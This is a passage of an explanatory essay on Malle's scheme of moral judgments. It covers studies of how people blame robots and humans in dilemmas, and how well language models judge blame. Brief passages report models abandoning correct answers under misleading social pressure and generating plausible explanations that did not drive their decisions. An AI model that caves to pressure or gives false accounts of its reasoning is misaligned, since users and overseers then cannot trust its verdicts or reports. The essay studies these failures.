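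The participants' own explanations fit this account. In the first strike study, 18% to 38% of those who judged the pilot mentioned the command structure, depending on his decision, compared with 4% to 17% of those who judged a machine. Malle reported these figures in *Perceived Mind and Morality of Machines*, a lecture from about 2019.

The third strike study tested whether the duty to follow orders was causing the pilot's extra blame for cancelling. In one version, the pilot checks in again with his commanders, who tell him that either option is supportable and that the decision is his. If the duty was the cause, this should remove most of the extra blame. The ordinary pilot got over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the authorised pilot only 8.5 points more. The researchers also made the drone seem less independent by dropping the word "autonomous" after its first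 mention, and the asymmetry between pilot and drone shrank to d = 0.11, which was not significant.

The evidence is only suggestive, and Malle and colleagues call it tentative. The effect of giving the pilot authority just missed significance (p = 0.07). Telling participants that the commanders would accept either choice may also have weakened the norm in favour of launching, which would reduce blame for cancelling regardless of what people thought of the pilot's reasons.

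In the mine nobody is giving orders, so Malle proposes a different justification. People can imagine how hard it would be to send a train into another man, so they understand why the repairman might not do it. They do not imagine a robot having the same difficulty. To test this, his group added to the story that the robot "struggles with the difficult decision" and was running out of time. The gap between human and robot in blame for inaction fell to d = 0.25, from about 0.60 with the standard story. Komatsu and colleagues infer that the asymmetry may have less to do with anything special about robots than with people being lenient towards humans.

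Malle's account has to explain opposite results in the two dilemmas. When both hold back, people blame the human less than the machine in the mine dilemma but more in the strike dilemma. Each time, Malle can point to a feature of the human's situation that fits the result, which is a weakness if he identifies the justification only after seeing the results. The experiment with the struggling robot is a better kind of test because it changes the proposed cause. But people may also see a robot that struggles as more human in general, and they might excuse it for that reason. Measuring how justified people thought each decision was, before asking about blame, would help to separate these explanations.

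If the account is right, it also provides some of the evidence Malle lacked in 2021 that justification affects wrongness judgments. In the strike study, people judged the pilot and the machines differently on wrongness as well as blame, but norm judgments in the later studies barely differed. This is an inference from the results, not Malle's own claim, and it is limited because the norm and wrongness judgments come from different studies.

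### The United States and Japan

Komatsu and colleagues compared two countries as another way to separate norms from blame. They reasoned that norms are products of a culture and should vary between countries. Blame depends on working out causes, intentions and reasons, which people do in much the same way everywhere, so the asymmetry in blame should appear in both.

Their first experiment repeated the mining dilemma with 503 Japanese participants, of whom 65% said it was permissible for the robot to switch the train and 55% said so for the human. Participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for switching, but blamed the robot more for not switching (30 points against 22).

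The second experiment ran in both countries at once and used a harder case. The agent can save four miners only by opening a chute that drops a load of coal onto the tracks, along with a worker, who dies. The share calling this permissible did not differ significantly among Americans (55% for the robot and 57% for the human), but it did among the Japanese (51% for the robot and 40% for the human). In both countries blame followed the pattern of the first experiment. The robot and the human got almost equal blame for opening the chute (42 and 41), but the robot got more for not opening it (24 against 14).

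These results broadly support the reasoning, though the American evidence is weaker. The gap in blame for inaction was smaller among the Americans (d = 0.24) than among the Japanese (d = 0.42), and was not statistically significant in the American sample alone. The Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21, while the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37, which could account for some of the difference in norms.

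The effect was clearer among people who had called opening the chute permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it. In both countries, these people blamed the robot about 17 points more than the human. Komatsu and colleagues say that such participants see inaction as a norm violation. This may be roughly true, since 94% of the people in Chen and Xie's study who called switching permissible also said that the agent should do it. But it does not strictly follow, because an action can be permitted without being required.

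This experiment also shows how much the exclusions can matter. Komatsu and colleagues removed 151 of the 703 people who had judged a robot. If all of them had given it no blame and been split evenly between the two decisions, the robot's average for inaction would have been about 19 instead of 24, roughly halving its gap with the human. Its average for opening the chute would have been about 33, well below the human's 41. The choice would still have affected blame less for the robot than for the human, but the difference would seem to come less from extra blame for a robot that does nothing and more from reduced blame for one that acts.

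### Comparisons by other groups

Outside these dilemmas, people often judge humans and machines similarly. In one experiment, participants read about a human, a group agent such as a company, or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. They judged how wrong the action was and how much blame the agent deserved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) cites the experiment as finding that people attributed relatively similar blame and mental states to all three. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, measured blame in stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Agents that violated a norm got more blame than those that conformed, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine.

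These findings need not conflict with Malle's. If the asymmetry comes from justifications, it should be weak or absent when an agent has broken a norm for no good reason. It should appear in dilemmas, where either choice violates a norm and the agent's reasons matter most. The evidence on self-driving cars is less settled. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites one study in which the automated driver got less blame than the human when both had made errors, and another in which automated drivers got more blame in every situation tested.

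A Finnish group questioned whether people prefer utilitarian robots, using dilemmas in which inaction was not an option. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with a total of 3,752 participants, in which a rescuer must choose whom to save. People judged a robot more positively when it rescued one innocent victim of an accident than when it rescued two people who had caused the accident. This suggests that people want more from a robot than saving the greatest number. However, how positively people see a decision is closest to an evaluation in Malle's scheme, so the result does not directly measure what people think a robot must do or how much blame it would deserve.

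Recent work has moved from robots in mines to AI systems that people use. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human and an AI system were involved in a hacking attack, and the researchers swapped their roles. When the AI had a moderate degree of agency, participants gave more blame to whichever of the two carried out the hacking. They also considered that agent more of a cause of the outcome and better able to foresee it. Malle's theory says blame depends on this sort of information. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (2025) examined how people punish a human, rather than an AI, for behaving selfishly after taking advice. Punishment did not differ between advice from an AI and advice from a person. The study did not measure any of the four kinds of judgment.

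Most of these stories omit who built the machine, and Chen and Xie found that this affects norm judgments. When they added that the company's engineers had programmed the repair robot, the share of participants who thought it could permissibly switch the train fell from 71% to 62%. When they asked instead whether the engineers could permissibly program it to do so, 63% said yes. Chen and Xie suggest that people hold programmers to stricter standards because programmers decide in advance and have time to reflect. Participants who disqualify a robot often bring up its programmers unprompted. The agreement that Malle and others have found between norms for humans and norms for robots may therefore depend partly on leaving the programmers out of the stories.

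## Which judgments an AI system would need to make

Malle discussed machines as judges in his earlier work with Scheutz, though not in his 2021 article. That earlier work is about moral competence, their term for the capacities an agent needs to live by a community's norms. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014) divided these capacities into four components. *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (Malle, 2015) made them five by separating moral vocabulary from norms.

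Malle preferred the term "competence" because he wanted to avoid the question of whether a robot could be a "moral agent". Scholars had proposed criteria for agency such as consciousness, free will and a soul, but he thought many of these raised more questions than they answered. He started instead with the capacities people expect of one another and asked which of them a robot could have. A robot might have some and lack others, or have them only to a degree, as children do.

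### The components of moral competence

The other components all depend on a system of norms. Malle thinks it would be pointless to program one in advance, because there are too many norms, they apply in very specific contexts, and people have to adjust them whenever two conflict. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) proposed that a robot's norms, like a person's, would have to be learnable, structured, sensitive to context and open to constant updating. Malle suggested that a robot could learn partly from novels, conversations and films, while people corrected its inferences. Developers have since done something similar on a huge scale by training language models on text and then on human feedback. Malle also wanted robots to learn by living among people, perhaps alongside children.

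Moral vocabulary includes words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), for violations ("reckless", "intentional") and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgive"). A robot would not need all these words at first. Voiklis and colleagues had 300 people rate 28 verbs of moral criticism and found that the verbs differed mainly in how intense the criticism was and whether the critic aimed it at the offender. Malle proposed starting a robot off with a few typical verbs of each sort.

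The remaining components are things a competent agent does. Moral judgments belong to moral cognition, which covers detecting violations and judging the people who commit them. Moral decision making is choosing one's own actions. Moral communication includes criticising others, explaining oneself and responding to criticism.

The idea that a robot needs all four kinds of judgment is an inference from Malle's later work, not a claim he makes. In 2015 he distinguished only two kinds, quick evaluations of events and more complex judgments of agents. He also thought that robots in different jobs would need different competences.

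### What each judgment requires

Malle described what a robot would need for two kinds of moral judgment. To evaluate events, it must divide what it sees and hears into separate events and pick out those that violate norms. It cannot compare every event with every norm, so it must use the setting to narrow the search to a few relevant norms. To blame someone, it must also work out what caused the event, infer the person's intentions and reasons from their behaviour, and consider what they could have done to prevent it.

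The requirements for norm judgments and wrongness judgments have to be inferred from how people make them. In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle describe judging permissibility as largely comparing a type of action with norms. A machine that worked this way could make many norm judgments without knowing what anyone was thinking, but it would need to infer intentions and reasons to judge wrongness.

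Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to review the nurse's tenfold overdose. The case is not Malle's, but under his scheme the system would need to make the following judgments.

| Judgment | What the system must find out |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | What dose the patient received and what happened to the patient |
| Norm judgment | What the doctor prescribed, what the ward's rules were, and whether they allowed exceptions, such as a new order by telephone |
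| Wrongness judgment | Whether the nurse knew what dose she was giving and meant to give it and, if so, why |
| Blame judgment | All of the above, plus whether the overdose caused the patient's collapse and who else contributed. If it was an accident, also which checks were the nurse's job, whether she could have noticed the error, and whether a check would have caught it |

The hospital's records would probably be enough for the first two rows but would help less with the third. A log might show that the nurse dismissed a warning on the infusion pump, but nurses who see many false warnings may dismiss them out of habit, so somebody would have to ask her why she did it. Blame for an accident also depends on things that perhaps nobody recorded, such as how alike the vials looked or how many patients she had that night. A system with only the records could properly report that something bad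 had happened and that the dose broke the rules, but it should not say how much the nurse was to blame.

Judging preventability involves imagining events that did not happen, even when all the facts are known. Malle acknowledges that people have considerable leeway in deciding what someone could have done or known, and a machine would have the same leeway. For example, it is easier to imagine a nurse reading the label twice than to judge whether a competent nurse would have done so on that shift.

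### Judging others and choosing what to do

An AI system that reviews incidents judges other people's conduct, while one that gives patients drugs must choose its own actions. Malle and Robbins treat judging conduct and choosing actions as distinct processes. Both draw on the same norms and similar information, but a finding about one may not hold for the other. An AI system that is good at judging nurses' conduct in stories could therefore still make bad decisions when caring for patients.

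In a 2014 interview with Brown University, Malle gave the example of a medical robot whose cancer patient begs for more morphine when the supervising doctor cannot be reached. The robot has to decide what it may or must do. In the terms of the 2021 article, this is a norm judgment about its own future action, and nobody has yet done anything that could be wrong or blameworthy. This seems to imply, though Malle does not say so, that a machine choosing an action relies mainly on norm judgments. These may not settle the matter, since one norm favours relieving pain and another forbids exceeding the prescription. Malle says such dilemmas require a real choice between imperfect options, each of which people could often justify by some accepted norm.

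A machine that never blamed anyone would still benefit from understanding blame. Malle suggests that if a robot can foresee a human objection to its planned action, and can give an acceptable explanation, the action has passed "a social criterion for moral behavior". Foreseeing the objection requires some model of how people blame. If the robot refuses the morphine, for example, the patient's family may say that it could have called another doctor, so a robot that foresaw this objection would call one before refusing.

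Such a model would have to describe how people blame robots, since people may not accept the same excuses from a robot as from a human. A robot that had learned only from cases of human wrongdoing could misjudge which of its own actions people would accept.

The criterion also has a gap, because an acceptable explanation can be false. Malle hopes that social robots will give truthful explanations by default. He thinks engineers could give a robot reliable access to its own reasoning, which the robot would then have to translate into beliefs and desires that people understand. Such access is harder to assume in a language model, which can generate a plausible reason for a decision even if that reason played no part in it.

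Malle says in his 2021 article that a justification reduces blame only if it upholds important norms or points to credible benefits for others. His experiments on the drone strike and the mining dilemma tested this for machines only indirectly, because the machines never justified their decisions.

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) studied robots that speak to advise someone facing a moral dilemma. People judged both human and robot advisers more positively for recommending the common good over one individual's life. But the advisers spoke before someone else's decision, so the result does not show whether a robot gets less blame when it gives good reasons for its own decision.

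### Tests of language models

Researchers who test language models often mix the kinds of moral judgment, much as psychologists did before 2021. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of language models' abilities, defines "moral judgment" as a single skill that includes classifying "actions, intentions, or outcomes" along ethical dimensions. But it separates this skill from whether a model acts on its stated principles, which resembles Malle's distinction between judgment and behaviour.

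The mixing is easiest to see in the prompts. One prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) lets the model answer only "It's good", "It's wrong" or "It's acceptable", which in Malle's terms are an evaluation, a wrongness judgment and a norm judgment. A model asked about the nurse who misread the label would have no correct answer to choose, because what happened was neither good nor acceptable, and on Malle's definition it was not morally wrong either.

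Another prompt in the same study, closer to blame, uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The model can blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or answer that it lacks information. These labels identify who is at fault but don't measure how much blame each person deserves, and Malle's 2021 article explicitly sets aside the question of "who is to blame?" among several candidates. The label for "neither" also means that everyone's actions were justified, but on Malle's account, someone who causes an accident that nobody could have prevented needs no justification to escape blame.

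Verdicts about fault can also be unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined how changes to a narrator's story affected models' verdicts. The models changed 54% of their verdicts that no one was at fault and 51% of those that everyone was, but only 9% of those that blamed the other party. Self-critical language from the narrator increased blame for the narrator, while self-justifying language tended to backfire. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, because a narrator who admits to a pattern of bad behaviour gives the model new information. Still, the results suggest that models' verdicts may be unreliable in cases like the overdose, where a nurse, a pharmacy and a hospital may share the blame.

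A good judge should change a verdict in response to new facts but not to pressure alone. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested nine models by putting misleading social pressure on them after they had answered correctly. On average, the models changed their answers on 37% of moral questions and 32% of factual ones. More capable models resisted the pressure better on factual questions but not on moral ones. However, the models had answered only about half the moral questions correctly before any pressure, roughly what guessing would achieve, so some of the answers they abandoned may have been lucky guesses. Uncertainty does not fully explain the result, because even models that were highly confident in their moral answers changed them more often than their factual answers.

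Changed verdicts alone cannot show whether models use intention and preventability as people do. Researchers could test this directly by varying one fact at a time, as Cushman did with people, and asking about each kind of judgment in a separate conversation. In the overdose case, they could change only whether the label was legible. A model that follows Malle's scheme should blame the nurse less when the label is illegible, but say in both versions that she did nothing morally wrong. If researchers then made the overdose deliberate, the model's judgments of both blame and wrongness should change.

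Stories like these give the model every relevant fact. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticised existing tests for this, for scoring verdicts rather than reasoning, and for rarely checking whether models notice that they need more information. They proposed assessing five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving moral reasons for them, reaching a coherent judgment and recognising gaps in the information. The hospital's system would need the last ability most, because a test story might mention that two vials looked alike, but in a real review the system would have to think to ask whether they did.

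### Right answers from the wrong process

Even a model that passed all these tests might only be imitating moral judgment. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes an argument by Haas and colleagues, who distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). A model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it, a danger they call a "facsimile problem". Their sense of "competence" is more demanding than Malle's, which refers to the capacities people expect of one another.

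Malle's scheme offers a partial answer, though he did not design it for this purpose. Because it specifies which facts should affect which judgment, researchers can change those facts in unfamiliar cases and see whether a model's answers change accordingly. A model that had only memorised typical verdicts would probably fail this test. If a model passed across many such cases, it would be hard to deny that it was using the right information, but it might still lack any lasting commitment to the norms it applied. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also mentions a proposal by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert to assess whether a model's justification survives scrutiny. Malle says people demand something similar of anyone who blames.

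*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack moral competence if the term implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Malle, however, sees little evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, so he thinks a robot without feelings might still judge competently, although he leaves the question to future research. He also suggests that a robot could show that it cares about something by attending to it, giving it priority and helping. Such behavior may be enough for people to work with a robot, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks caring requires feeling.

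*Robot Morality* (2017) criticises Malle's account more directly, calling it too simple, internally inconsistent and too closely tied to the ordinary idea of a person. The last criticism has some merit, because Malle avoided asking whether robots are moral agents but still suggested that it might be unethical to deny all moral standing to robots with enough competence.

### Whether machines should voice blame

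A machine that can judge blame accurately may still have good reason not to voice its judgments. Malle notes that people normally earn the right to criticise others by accepting moral judgment themselves. Participants who refuse to judge a robot morally would therefore presumably not accept criticism from one, though this is an inference. He also expects people to see robots as low in status, and people of low status are not always free to criticise. Soldiers often don't report a comrade's violations out of loyalty, and Malle thinks a unit would probably reject a robot that did. He suggests that robots may first have to earn trust and should then announce that they are obliged to report violations.

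Voiklis and Malle describe studies in which people disapproved of overly harsh criticism for mild violations but were more tolerant of overly gentle criticism. This suggests that a machine unsure of the facts should choose the gentler criticism.

Malle's point that blame, unlike punishment, can be taken back suggests another objection, which he does not make. If an AI system's finding goes into the nurse's personnel file before anyone has heard her side, it works more like a punishment. The hospital could instead have the system list the evidence it has and what is missing, and leave blame to people who can question her and change their minds.

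Malle does see advantages in a machine that speaks up. It could refuse an immoral order without fearing rejection, and it could criticise without anger. He imagines a robot privately warning a police officer or teacher who is about to violate a norm, which would give the person less reason to become defensive. He calls this "anticipatory moral criticism", but in the terms of his 2021 article it is closer to a norm judgment than to blame. A system could tell the nurse "That is ten times the prescribed dose" as she filled the syringe, without knowing her motives or whether she was tired, and she would still have time to stop.
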